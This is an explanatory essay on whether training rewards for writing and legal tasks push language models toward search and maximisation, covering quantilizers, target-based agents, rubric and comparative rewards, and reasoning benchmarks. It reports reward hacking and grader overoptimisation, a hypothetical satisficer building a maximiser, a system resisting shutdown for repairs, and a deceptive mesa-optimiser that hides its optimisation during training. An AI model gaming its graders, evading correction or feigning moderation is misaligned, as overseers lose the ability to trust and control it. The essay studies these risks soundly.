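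Suppose developers train two models to set bail conditions from a short menu, and the grader accepts nearly every option. One model takes the first condition that seems reasonable. The other compares the whole menu and picks the condition it predicts will keep reoffending lowest. Both pass almost every time, so training does not favor the one that stops early. If a court later lets the models impose any condition they like, the model that stops early may keep doing so, while the other puts every defendant under permanent house arrest.

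A pass mark can even give the maximiser a small advantage. For example, a grader might score essays out of ten and pass those that get at least 5, while a model's predictions of the score are typically off by about one point in either direction. If the model stops at the first draft it predicts will get 5, that draft will fail about half the time. Drafts with a predicted score of 7 pass about 98% of the time, so training will favour a model that aims well above the mark. Aiming even higher adds little, because going from 7 to 9 can raise the pass rate by only about two more percentage points.

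Once an answer reaches the pass mark, a model gains no reward for extra effort, but it isn't penalised for it either. To penalise it, developers would have to reduce the reward for extra search or for answers that exceed the pass mark by too much. The rewards they actually use for writing may not have a pass mark at all.

### Designs that are meant to stop

Some AI safety researchers have tried to build the limit into the system itself. *Mild optimisation* covers designs that pursue a goal without pushing it to an extreme. The simplest version, a naive satisficer, tries to get as much utility as possible, but its utility is capped. Utility is a number for how much the system's goal favours an outcome. Suppose an AI system has to keep a lighthouse lamp lit until dawn. It gets 1 if the lamp stays lit and 0 if it goes out, so it gains nothing from a brighter lamp or a second lighthouse.

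The ceiling doesn't make the system moderate, because the system can always make success a little more certain. Perhaps a spare bulb gives a 99% chance that the lamp stays lit, and a second generator raises this to 99.9%. Cutting off the village's electricity to protect the supply might raise it to 99.99%. A system that maximises its expected utility will cut off the village for that small gain.

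An expected-utility satisficer instead accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold, such as 0.95. The spare bulb now qualifies, but so does cutting off the village. The rule doesn't determine which one the system picks, so the outcome depends on the order in which it considers them. Simon noticed the same gap in his own theory. A chess player who finds a forced checkmate usually plays it without looking for another, but Simon couldn't predict which one the player would find first.

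### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed filling this gap with a random choice. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her design, the *quantilizer*, which starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. *When to use quantilization* defines a q-quantilizer as a system that ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

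If γ(a) is the probability of action a in the trusted distribution, the quantilizer's probability of choosing it is

Q(a) = γ(a)/q if a is in the top fraction q, and 0 otherwise

(An action that straddles the boundary gets only part of its share.) So no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. For any harm the designers left out of the utility function, the expected amount is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be if the system simply drew from that distribution.

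In the lighthouse example, suppose the trusted distribution contains 1,000 plans that human keepers are equally likely to use. One of them, cutting off the village, would keep the lamp lit best but do $1 million of damage. The others would do no damage.

| How the plan is chosen | Plans in the running | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| At random, like a human keeper | 1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | Top 100 | $10,000 |
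| 0.01-quantilizer | Top 10 | $100,000 |
| Maximiser | Top 1 | $1 million |

The bound gives little protection against harmful actions that are already common in the trusted distribution. If human keepers cut off the village one night in ten, a 0.1-quantilizer might do so every night. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves higher expected utility.

A quantilizer is a satisficer that draws its candidate plans from a trusted distribution. If a system draws plans at random from that distribution and takes the first whose expected utility reaches a threshold, it chooses each plan with the same probability as a q-quantilizer, where q is the probability that a drawn plan reaches the threshold. It examines 1/q plans on average, so it is still searching.

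Pass/fail training can produce the same distribution. In Dymetman's analysis, the smallest change is to remove the failing answers. If training does only this, the trained model is a quantilizer over its original answers, with q equal to its original pass rate. If half of its stories passed before training, no story becomes more than twice as likely. For the Sunday contract, the limit is 25 times. Training on tasks with high pass rates can therefore be mild, since it need not make any rare and strange answer much more common.

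This claim applies to the model's answers and is little evidence about its internal process. Training can also go well beyond the smallest change, as it did in Dymetman's toy experiment.

### Objections to mild optimisation

Critics of satisficing point out that a satisficer might build a maximiser, or turn itself into one. If the lamp-keeping system can write software, it could create a second system that pursues the goal without limit. That plan easily clears a threshold of 0.95, and may take less effort than looking after the lamp. MIRI replied that a quantilizer has some protection against this because it imitates the best tenth of a keeper's plans, which don't necessarily include handing control to a maximiser. If keepers almost never build such machines, the quantilizer will almost never do so either.

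The forum post *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, which defends quantilizers, concedes that a quantilizer may still produce a maximiser if it builds a successor or modifies itself. The post's best guess at a remedy is to penalise plans that give the system much more power than expected.

Repeated choices weaken the guarantee too. If a system quantilizes ten decisions in a row with q = 0.1, a particular harmful sequence can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as in the trusted distribution. The problem would be even worse for a model that writes one token at a time, since choosing each of 100 tokens from the better half of the options could make a given passage about 10³⁰ times as likely. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* suggests quantilizing over whole plans and then choosing each step to match that distribution, which keeps the limit on the whole plan. MIRI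 also notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

Moderation also doesn't remove conflicts between the system's goal and what people want. If the villagers want to switch off the lamp at midnight for repairs, even a system that needs only a 95% chance of success has a reason to stop them. Choosing at random among ordinary plans only makes an extreme response less likely.

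A quantilizer also sacrifices some performance, because it may pick a good plan instead of the best one. A designer who wants exceptional results has to make q very small, which weakens the bound and slows the search. Finding a plan in the top millionth by random sampling takes about a million attempts, so the designer would want a more efficient search method, which may no longer sample fairly from the trusted distribution.

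*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* tries to set q according to how reliable the system's measure of success is. A measure can work well for ordinary plans and fail for extreme ones, so a system that picks the plan with the highest estimated value is likely to pick one whose value it has overestimated. If the designers can bound the measure's average error for ordinary plans, they can calculate how far the system can move from those plans before the estimates become unreliable. A better measure justifies a smaller q. In some of the post's simulated examples, the best policy also avoids the plans with the highest estimates, because those estimates are too noisy.

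The post acknowledges that this would severely restrict what a system can do until researchers get much better at teaching AI systems what people value, and that developers would be tempted to bypass the restriction. A commenter questioned whether the proposal was distinctive, arguing that nearly any method that holds a system back can be described as the best protection against some kind of error. The commenter's examples included the common practice of penalising a model for moving too far from its starting behaviour. On this view, developers already limit optimisation, and the useful question is which errors a given limit protects against.

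### Aiming for a target instead of a minimum

SatisfIA, a research project on AI systems that don't maximise, replaces the minimum with a target. A satisficer with a goal of at least four apples can meet it by getting four thousand. The project's basic design instead aims for an expected total of exactly four, so getting more is as much a failure as getting fewer.

In an example adapted from the project, an agent's target is to buy an average of four apples. It can walk to a market and arrive in time, or take public transport and have a two-thirds chance of arriving before the market closes. Once there, it can buy one or two packs of three apples. It can meet the target by walking and buying two packs one time in three and one pack otherwise, or by taking public transport and always buying two packs if it arrives in time. Because both policies meet the target, the designers can use other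 criteria to choose between them, such as which has more predictable results.

A system can hit a target on average without acting moderately. The project's example is a system meant to return the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level. It could choose at random between causing an ice age and causing runaway warming, with the odds set to give the right average. To avoid this, the project's agent looks at each step for actions that fall slightly short of the target or slightly overshoot it, and mixes them. The researchers proved that this method meets the target on average if the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions and the target lies between the lowest and highest averages the agent could achieve.

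According to the project, targets allow the same freedom as large acceptable sets do in the argument about judgement tasks. A great many policies can meet a target, while usually only one or very few maximise something. But this freedom doesn't reduce the agent's planning. Before it acts, it calculates the highest and lowest totals it could expect from every situation it might reach, which can take more work than finding the maximum alone.

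SatisfIA also assumes that designers must write the decision procedure by hand rather than let it emerge from training. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* leaves more room for training, and describes a training objective that a model would satisfy perfectly by behaving like a quantilizer. However, the post warns that the trained model could be a deceptive mesa-optimiser, which holds back during training to appear to be optimising less strongly than it is. Such a model would give the moderate answers that training rewards while still searching for the maximum.

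## Do the rewards used for writing and judgement stop at "good enough"?

The argument's second premise is that training rewards all acceptable answers about equally. A developer could do this for stories by having a grader mark each one pass or fail. But many published methods for training models to write give better stories higher rewards, even when the others are good. They use a score learned from readers' choices, add up points on a rubric, or compare a model's own stories with each other.

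### Scores learned from choices

A *preference model* is a reward model that developers train on choices between two answers to the same prompt. It gives each answer a score, s. The standard formula linking scores to choices, the Bradley–Terry model, is

P(a reader prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

Suppose 73 of 100 readers prefer the story in which the lighthouse keeper drowns to the one in which he marries. Training a preference model on these choices pushes its scores for the two stories about 1 point apart, because 1/(1 + e⁻¹) is about 0.73. All 100 readers might have been content with either story, but the model can't learn this from their choices because they were asked only which story they preferred.

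The formula also doesn't define a passing score. It uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes none of its predictions. A model trained on these scores gets a higher reward for the drowning than for the marriage, no matter how many readers would accept both.

The scores are equal only if readers split evenly, which can happen because they have strong opposing tastes or because they are indifferent. *RLMR* (2025) describes a preference model of this kind for creative writing, trained on 200,000 examples in which people picked the better of two responses based on factors such as quality, style and how well each followed the prompt.

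### Points on a rubric

A rubric breaks quality into separate criteria, and an AI judge checks the answer against each one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics specific to each prompt to train models on medical and scientific questions. In the version that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, each criterion has a weight, and the reward is the weight of the criteria the answer meets divided by the total weight. (An answer meets a negative criterion by avoiding the fault it describes.)

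A rubric for Tom's case might give 5 points for dealing with the altar silver, 3 for a verdict that follows from the reasons and 2 for plain prose. A draft that meets only the first two criteria earns 0.8 and one that meets all three earns 1, though a court might accept either. *Writer-R1* (2026) uses a similar reward for open-ended writing. An AI judge gives each item a whole number of points, and the reward is the total divided by the maximum.

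Rubric rewards therefore still encourage improvement after an answer is acceptable, but only until it earns full marks. Two stories with full marks get the same reward, as they would under a pass/fail reward.

### Stories that compete with each other

A *comparative reward* depends on whether an answer is preferred to other answers. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had a model write eight stories for each prompt and an AI judge compare every pair. Each story's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. They trained the model with a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward from each story's reward but doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards.

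With four stories instead of eight, all of them acceptable, the rewards might look like this:

| Story | Pass/fail reward | Push under pass/fail | Comparisons won | Comparative reward | Push under comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keeper drowns | 1 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | +0.50 |
| The keeper repairs the lamp | 1 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | +0.17 |
| The keeper marries | 1 | 0 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
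| The keeper retires | 1 | 0 | 0 of 3 | 0.00 | −0.50 |

The push is the story's reward minus the group's average. The model learns nothing from this group under pass/fail grading, because all four stories pass and get the same reward. If the grader compares the stories instead, the model learns to write more drownings and fewer retirements.

The average comparative reward is always one half, because every comparison has one winner and one loser. Even if the model improves until all its stories are as good as its earlier winners, each comparison still has a loser. The signal fades only when the judge can no longer tell the stories apart. Its choices then become random, and their effects on the model tend to cancel out. In Simon's terms, a comparative reward raises the aspiration level automatically, since the standard is always the model's own current average.

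Other developers use variations on this idea. *Writing-Zero* also compares a model's samples with each other and needs no outside example. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) makes fewer comparisons by picking one story from each group at random and judging the others against it. *UniCreative* (2026) defends comparison by arguing that creative writing has no definitive right answer, and that relative preferences fit human intuition better and vary less with the difficulty of the prompt.

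*Writing-RL* (2025) instead compares each piece with a fixed, high-quality reference, and the model earns a positive reward only if its piece wins. The reference is a kind of pass mark, but it is set far above "good enough". AI judges tend to favour whichever piece they see first, so the developers always put the model's piece second to make winning harder.

### Thirteen criteria, one at a time

Motwani and colleagues designed their method to fix a problem with ordinary rubric rewards. When they trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on a fixed rubric with absolute scores, the training score climbed almost to its ceiling, leaving little more reward to gain. But the model's win rate against its starting version, as assessed by another judge, did not improve consistently, and by that judge's assessment the stories could still have been much better.

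Their alternative has two parts. The first is the comparative reward, judged by a frozen copy of the starting model, so the method needs no stronger model or human ratings. The second is a rubric that starts with one criterion, whether the story does what the prompt asks, and adds another every 100 steps, including plot, character, dialogue and finally originality. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the earlier ones share the other half. The researchers chose 100 steps after training models on single criteria. Those models kept improving on their own criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked around step 100 and then declined.

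With thirteen criteria, training continued to improve the stories past 1,000 steps, while the fixed-rubric version levelled off within a few hundred. The researchers also tested each part separately on FictionBench, a set of story prompts on which the model GPT-5.2 picks the better of two stories:

| Reward | Criteria | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute score | All at once | 57.5% |
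| Absolute score | Added over time | 55.7% |
| Comparison | All at once | 69.6% |
| Comparison | Added over time | 73.9% |

Most of the gain on this test came from comparison. Each test used only 40 pairs of stories, which GPT-5.2 judged seven times each, so the difference between the last two rows could be noise. On health questions, however, adding criteria over time gave most of the benefit, even with absolute scores. Motwani and colleagues suggest this is because a judge can check a health criterion, such as whether an answer lists side effects, more reliably than it can score a plot.

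A version trained with a common safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, won only 50.5% of comparisons. The penalty held the model back so much that training barely improved it.

The strongest evidence that the stories really improved is that people preferred them. Three professional annotators with creative writing experience each compared 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model wrote which. They chose the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.548, which is moderate agreement.

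But the experiment didn't record how many of the starting model's stories were acceptable. Qwen3-4B is a weak writer by current standards, and even after training it won only 27.9% of comparisons with an untrained model from the same family about three and a half times its size. Some of the improvement may have come from turning bad stories into passable ones, which a pass/fail reward would also encourage. The experiment's reward doesn't distinguish between making a bad story passable and making a passable story excellent, so there is no reason for the pressure to stop once stories are acceptable.

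### Choosing among drafts

The method relies on the idea that it is easier to recognise a good story than to write one. To test this, Motwani and colleagues had a model write N stories for the same prompt, compare every pair and choose the story that won most often. GPT-5.2 then compared the chosen story with a single draft. The chosen story won more than half the time from N = 2 onwards, and its win rate rose with N. They tested two models, and the one with 8 billion parameters gained more at every N than the one with 4 billion.

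If choosing among drafts improves fiction, then search can help even when a task has many acceptable answers. Motwani and colleagues also calculated that, with two drafts, the expected gain in quality is the average difference between them multiplied by how far the judge's accuracy exceeds one half, where accuracy is weighted toward pairs that differ more.

Suppose two drafts differ by 0.2 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge picks the better one 75% of the time regardless of the difference. Letting the judge choose adds 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05, over picking a draft at random. Under a pass/fail reward with a 99% pass rate, even a perfect judge would add only about 0.01. Models trained with comparative rewards are in the first case.

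The model wrote out these drafts as complete stories and compared them in separate steps, so the result doesn't show that it searches internally while it writes. It also doesn't show that training would favour internal search. Motwani and colleagues proved that, under an idealised form of training with small steps, a comparative reward raises the quality of the model's first draft in proportion to the same gain. A model can therefore learn to write the kind of story that would have won, without comparing anything as it writes. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* would call this amortised optimisation.

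The result also depends on AI judges, because one model chose the story and another assessed the choice. The human annotators compared only the trained model with the starting model. If AI judges share tastes that people lack, the chosen drafts could win more often without being better. Judges also differed in the main results, where Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the trained model's stories in 59.2% of pairs on another writing test and GPT-5.2 preferred them in 69.3%. When Claude scored stories one at a time, it gave the trained model a slightly lower average than the starting model.

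Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, found a more serious bias. They took high-quality research papers, removed a section from each, and had a language model write a replacement. AI judges comparing the two versions preferred the model's section between 63.5% and 84.6% of the time, depending on the judge and the writing model. When the judges scored the sections with AI-written rubrics, the model's section always won. Those results concern academic prose, but in a separate test on stories, the weakest of several judges also ranked a model's writing above the published author's.

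### Pleasing the grader

If a grader is an imperfect stand-in for readers, pressure beyond "good enough" may raise the grader's score without improving the answer, which researchers call *overoptimisation*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they treated one large preference model as the true standard and trained smaller models to imitate it. They then used the smaller models as graders and tracked the true score.

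The true score rose at first and then fell. When the grader picked the best of n answers, the true score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the chosen answers and the original ones. The constant α sets how fast the true score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the grader's errors eat into the gain. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed that it predicted the results for up to 60,000. A slightly different formula, with the same rise and fall, fitted reinforcement learning.

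With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, and a single draft scored at 0, the draft an imperfect grader picks from 16 has a true score of about 0.90. Its pick from 150 reaches the maximum of 1.00, but its pick from 60,000 scores only about 0.66. A moderate amount of search is therefore better than none or too much. Training doesn't by itself keep search at a moderate level, because the model's reward comes from the grader's score and not the true one.

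According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), later work found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) looked for this pattern in creative writing. During training, an AI judge repeatedly picked the better of two stories by the model. A larger judge, trained on votes on Reddit stories, rated the model's progress.

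In one run, the model's rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. These are Elo ratings, and on the usual Elo scale a gap of 302 points means that the larger judge would prefer the earlier version's story about 85% of the time. Other runs declined much less. Models trained with judges that gave a verdict without first writing out their reasoning lost an average of 60 points from their peak, compared with 130 for judges that reasoned first. The larger judge agreed with the Reddit votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories, but no person rated the trained models' stories, so it isn't certain that readers would have noticed the same decline.

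In one of the runs without written reasoning, 94% of the stories at the model's highest rating opened with the same line. Under continued pressure, the model had apparently learned a formula that scored well with the judge. A comparative reward still favours better stories after every story is acceptable, but a model may respond by learning another heuristic. The second premise of the argument about judgement tasks can therefore be false while the conclusion still holds.

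Rubrics can go wrong in a similar way. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that a model's total rubric score can rise while its scores on some aspects of quality fall. In the medical experiment from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training improved the coverage of clinical answers by 5 points, but their appropriateness fell by 28 points, to less than half its original level. Writing did better in the same study, and both outside judges preferred the trained model.

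Some of these failures come from careless judging. Mahmoud and colleagues used a weak AI judge to train models on medical questions. Among criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit, the share that three stronger judges all rejected grew from 39% to 65% during training. The weak judge often gave credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. A judge like that might reward a ruling in Tom's case for "discussing the altar silver and explaining why it doesn't settle the matter" when the ruling only mentions the silver.

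A much stronger judge did not fully solve the problem. Rubric-based assessments still favoured the trained model, but strong judges comparing the answers without a rubric favoured the starting model. The rubric had mostly rewarded answers for what they included, so the trained model's answers were more complete, but they were also less accurate, concise and relevant.

Li and colleagues tried to correct the rubrics. They had an AI system revise its instructions for writing rubrics until expert human writing scored higher than a model's, then trained a model on the new rubrics. In a blind test on story continuations, the trained model beat its starting version 19 to 1, and a similar test on sections of research papers ended 16 to 2. The samples were tiny, and the researchers did the judging. For research papers, they then repeated the process with new rubrics aimed at the remaining differences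 between the model's writing and the experts'.

Adding criteria over time and rewriting the rubric both counter overoptimisation by replacing a standard the model has exhausted. They also prevent the model from settling into earning full marks for everything it writes. The better developers become at preventing overoptimisation in this way, the less the second premise will describe their training.

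### Rewards that do resemble a pass mark

Some training set-ups for open-ended tasks come closer to a reward that stops at "good enough". *RLMR* includes a pass-or-fail check on a prompt's explicit constraints. If a prompt asks for a first-person story under 500 words with a storm in it, a story that meets two of these conditions fails, just like one that meets none. The developers reasoned that meeting only some constraints is as bad as failing completely. But they combine this check with the preference model, so stories that meet every constraint can still earn different rewards.

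Jin and colleagues used a similar combination for web applications. An application in the wrong format or with coding errors earns 0, and one that fails to run earns 0.1. An application that runs earns between 0.2 and 1, depending on how many requirements it violates and how badly. Two very different applications that meet every requirement both earn 1. The premise therefore holds exactly for applications that meet every requirement, although meeting them all is hard.

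In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the AI judge during training with simple checks based on a good reference answer. One check looks for important keywords in the right order, and others cover features like length and formatting. If the reference mentions a lamp, a storm and a boat in that order, an answer that mentions only the lamp and the boat gets two-thirds of the keyword credit. This reward has a maximum, but it can fit poorly when many different answers are acceptable. An excellent story about a marriage would lose marks for leaving out the storm. Using three references instead of one, and counting the best match for each key point, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

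The simplest way to set a pass mark is rejection sampling with a pass/fail grader. If the developer trains the model equally on all of its own stories that pass, the training doesn't favour the best story over a merely passable one. If the developer keeps only the best story from each batch, selection depends on how the stories compare with each other.

### Rewards for legal tasks

Rewards for legal tasks often depend on reaching a specific outcome, which is stricter than accepting any good enough answer. *LegalEvolver* (2026) trains a system to predict the outcome of court cases and mainly rewards it for matching the actual judgment. It also rewards searching legal databases well, which helps the system learn even when its prediction is wrong. *Unilaw-R1* (2025) uses an AI judge to check a model's reasoning for logic and legal validity, but one of the judge's criteria is agreement with the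 expected outcome.

Both set-ups treat one outcome as correct, as Dworkin would, but only because a court chose it or a dataset lists it. In a case like the extortion one from the 1974 sentencing study, a model trained on one judge's record would lose reward for a sentence that another judge might have given. If the recorded verdict in Tom's case enforced the contract, the 100 otherwise acceptable drafts that refuse to enforce it would no longer earn full reward. The bits of selection needed for full reward would rise only from 4.6 to 5.1, but the model would now have to work out which verdict the court had chosen.

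Other legal rewards leave more room for different answers. *LexReward* (2026) turns a list of qualities that legal writing should have into rubrics and preference data, and uses them to train a reward model. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) sorts the items in a rubric for legal practice into core requirements, penalties for errors, and bonuses for helpful but optional nuance, so a model can earn more reward by going beyond an acceptable answer.

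*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes a reward that needs no human or AI grader, for translating laws into formal code. A proof-checking program would assign each translation one of three levels of reward. All translations that reached the top level would earn the same, so this reward would have a pass mark, but translating laws into code leaves much less room for judgement than deciding a case.

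## Does step-by-step reasoning help as much in writing and law as in mathematics?

If judgement tasks put little pressure on a model to search, then search should improve its stories and rulings less than its mathematics. Researchers can check this indirectly, because many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. In that reasoning, a model working on a mathematics problem may try one method, find that it fails and start again. Developers train these *reasoning models* with reinforcement learning, and some models let users switch the written reasoning off.

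Written reasoning can include search, but a model that writes one outline and follows it doesn't compare alternatives. The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimiser concerns search inside the network, which may leave no trace in the text. A model may gain a lot from written reasoning because it can't do the same search internally, or gain nothing because it already does that search internally or because a stored pattern gives an equally good answer. A small gain is therefore only weak evidence that training put little pressure on the model to learn internal search.

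### Large gains in mathematics, small gains in writing

Sprague and colleagues (2024) concluded in *To CoT or not to CoT?* that written reasoning, or "chain of thought", helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic problems. They did this work before most developers began training models specifically to reason.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with newer reasoning models in *R²-Write*. They used two writing tests scored by AI graders, WritingBench and HelloBench, and two mathematics tests with exact answers, MATH500 and the harder AIME 2025, a competition for school students. The scores below are listed first without written reasoning, then with it.

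| Models | WritingBench | HelloBench | MATH500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78.2 → 79.1 | 79.8 → 80.4 | 88.2 → 97.5 | 24.6 → 73.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2 → 71.8 | 71.9 → 72.2 | 86.8 → 96.4 | 20.9 → 67.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 and R1 | 78.8 → 79.0 | 77.4 → 78.0 | 92.2 → 98.8 | 43.9 → 87.5 |

Only the Qwen3-8B row compares the same model with reasoning off and on. The other rows compare related models whose training also differed, but the pattern is the same.

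The models had much more room to improve on AIME than on the writing tests. They had less room on MATH500, yet reasoning removed about 73% of Qwen3-8B's errors there. On WritingBench, reasoning closed about 2% of the gap to a perfect score. A perfect score may be unattainable, but the same model reached 83.8 after further training, so it had at least 12 points to gain.

Liu and colleagues also had an AI model sort the steps in the written reasoning into five types. In mathematics, the models often checked results or backtracked from mistakes, which helped them reach correct answers. In writing, they mostly set subgoals, such as choosing a setting and then planning the ending, and rarely checked or backtracked. Setting subgoals is part of how Simon's architect designs a house, but rejecting an option and trying another is closer to search. The models therefore searched less in their written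 reasoning on writing tasks, which could explain why reasoning helped them less there.

### Teaching a model to revise

Liu and colleagues thought models might write better if they learned to check their work. To create examples, they had one model draft an answer and another criticise it against a rubric. The first model then rewrote the criticism as its own second thoughts, with phrases like "Wait, I found that", and revised the draft. The researchers kept only the revisions that raised the score.

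They trained Qwen3-8B to imitate 3,000 of these examples, then used reinforcement learning on 5,000 more prompts. Part of the reward came from an AI judge that compared the model's answer with a strong reference answer. The rest depended on whether the model identified a real problem when it reconsidered and made a suitable change to its final answer.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | WritingBench score |
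|---|---|
| No extra training | 71.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 78.4 |
| Imitating a larger model's reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 80.2 |
| Imitating revision, then reinforcement learning | 82.2 |
| The same, with a reward for useful second thoughts | 83.8 |

The comparison model that imitated ordinary reasoning gained more than 8 points, so most of the 12-point improvement did not require training on revision. The remaining 3.6 points are the best estimate of how much learning to revise added. In another comparison, before any reinforcement learning, a model that imitated the full examples scored 80.7, while one that imitated only their final answers scored 76.7. The revised examples also contained feedback from a separate judge, so some of the advantage may come from that feedback rather than from revising.

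The extra reward for useful second thoughts shortened the model's reasoning by about 20%, so the higher score didn't come from longer reasoning. About 70% of the helpful revisions on WritingBench improved general quality, such as clarity or depth. Another 20% corrected facts or logic, and about 10% made the answer better match the request. A pass/fail reward would do little to encourage more clarity or depth in essays that already passed.

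### Why reasoning adds so little without extra training

The small gains in the first comparison could mean that search does little to improve writing. They could also arise because developers had rewarded reasoning mainly in mathematics and programming, or because AI graders failed to detect improvements in the writing.

The revision experiment and Motwani and colleagues' finding that choosing among complete drafts improved stories both suggest that search can help in writing. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *OPERA* that the quality of the reasoning also matters. When Qwen3-8B wrote the final piece using reasoning from one of three stronger models, its score on a creative-writing test rose from 25.7 to 26.3, 27.6 or 31.8, depending on the model that supplied it. Some of this gain may come from plot ideas or phrases that the smaller model could copy, which would not require search.

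Jiang and colleagues then trained models to reflect without using an AI judge as the reward. Part of their reward counts how often a second thought raises the probability the model gives to a reference answer. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B's average score on a set of mostly writing tests rose from 18.5 to 41.0. The researchers also trained the model to imitate up to 20,000 worked examples, so reflection may account for only part of the improvement. Like other rewards based on a reference answer, theirs makes an open-ended task more like one with a single answer.

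In *SARL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) needed no reference answers because they rewarded Qwen3-4B only for the structure of its reasoning. Their program groups similar steps, such as calculations or checks, and links two groups when the model moves from one to the other. The reward is higher when the groups form tightly connected clusters with short paths between them. In separate training runs, the average score on WildBench, a test of varied user requests, rose by 30–35%, and the average on four mathematics tests rose by 9–12%. The tests use different scales, so these percentages don't show that open-ended tasks benefited more. But the gains suggest that existing training had left models with poor reasoning habits on tasks without an answer key.

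It is harder to tell whether AI graders miss improvements, because they can also report improvements that readers don't notice. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared AI graders with readers directly. Seven students of English or psychology read 60 pairs of short stories without knowing which model wrote which. They chose stories by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 over those by DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model, 42.9% of the time. They chose GPT-5 over the older GPT-4o 60.0% of the time at one reasoning setting and 62.9% at a higher one, though those models differ in many ways besides reasoning. None of these results differed clearly from an even split, and the study was too small to detect modest preferences reliably.

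A panel of AI judges preferred the reasoning model in 59 of the 60 pairs, while the human readers gave it only 55.2% of their votes. The AI judges tended to give higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, and GPT-5's sentences were shorter. This can't explain all of their preference, because they also favoured DeepSeek-R1, whose sentences were about as long as V3's. AI graders can exaggerate the benefit of reasoning as well as miss it, so human readers need to check the gains from R²-Write, OPERA and SARL.

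A small difference in average scores can also reflect a consistent preference. The AI judges scored DeepSeek-R1's stories only 0.21 points higher than V3's on a five-point scale, but R1's story had the higher average score in 19 of 20 pairs. The 0.9-point gain on WritingBench might likewise reflect a small but consistent improvement.

The students disagreed with one another almost as often as chance would predict. Some chose the reasoning model in most pairs, and others mainly chose the other model. They may have found many of the stories equally good, but their choices also suggested that they valued different qualities, such as clarity or emotional force. If so, longer reasoning can't produce a story that they all prefer, although it might help a model satisfy a particular reader.

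### Exact answers and essays in law

Some legal tasks have one correct answer and others have many acceptable ones, so they can help separate the effect of the subject from the effect of having many acceptable answers. Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, tested a precisely defined version of the common legal skill of explaining why an earlier case should not decide a new one.

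Suppose a company sues a former employee for copying a secret recipe. In an earlier case, the employee won partly because the company had shown its recipe to outsiders. This company has not, so its lawyer can stress the difference. The employee's lawyer can downplay that difference if another fact supports the same point, such as the company leaving the recipe unguarded. Zhang and colleagues turned arguments like these into formal rules so a program could calculate the right answers.

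Two versions of Qwen3-235B, one with written reasoning and one without, both scored 100% when they only had to list the differences between two cases. When they had to say whether one side could stress a difference and the other side could play it down, the reasoning version scored 78.7% and the non-reasoning version scored 30.0%. Guessing would score about 25%, since there were four possible answers. On the hardest task, finding every difference that one side could stress and the other side could not play down, the reasoning version scored 34.0% and the non-reasoning version scored zero.

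Longer reasoning did not guarantee a better answer. On the task about stressing and playing down differences, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens of reasoning when it was wrong and 3,081 when it was right. This may be because harder cases required more reasoning.

*BenGER* (2026) tested the same two versions of Qwen3-235B on German legal reasoning. Written reasoning added 3.5 points on one set of tasks and 4.1 on another, compared with 49 points when the models had to judge whether lawyers could stress or play down a difference. The smaller gains fit the argument about judgement tasks, but the tests also differed in language and grading. A legal essay usually works through the rule, the facts and the conclusion, so a model that doesn't reason before answering may still reason step by step in its answer.

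*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer comparison because it varies the number of choices while keeping the legal questions the same. The comparison uses 385 questions based on law exams at the University of Zurich, with one correct answer among 4, 8, 16 or 32 choices.

| Choices | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 (with reasoning) | R1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.6% | 57.5% | −1.0 points |
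| 8 | 36.1% | 44.1% | +8.0 points |
| 16 | 28.9% | 36.9% | +8.0 points |
| 32 | 16.0% | 24.9% | +8.9 points |

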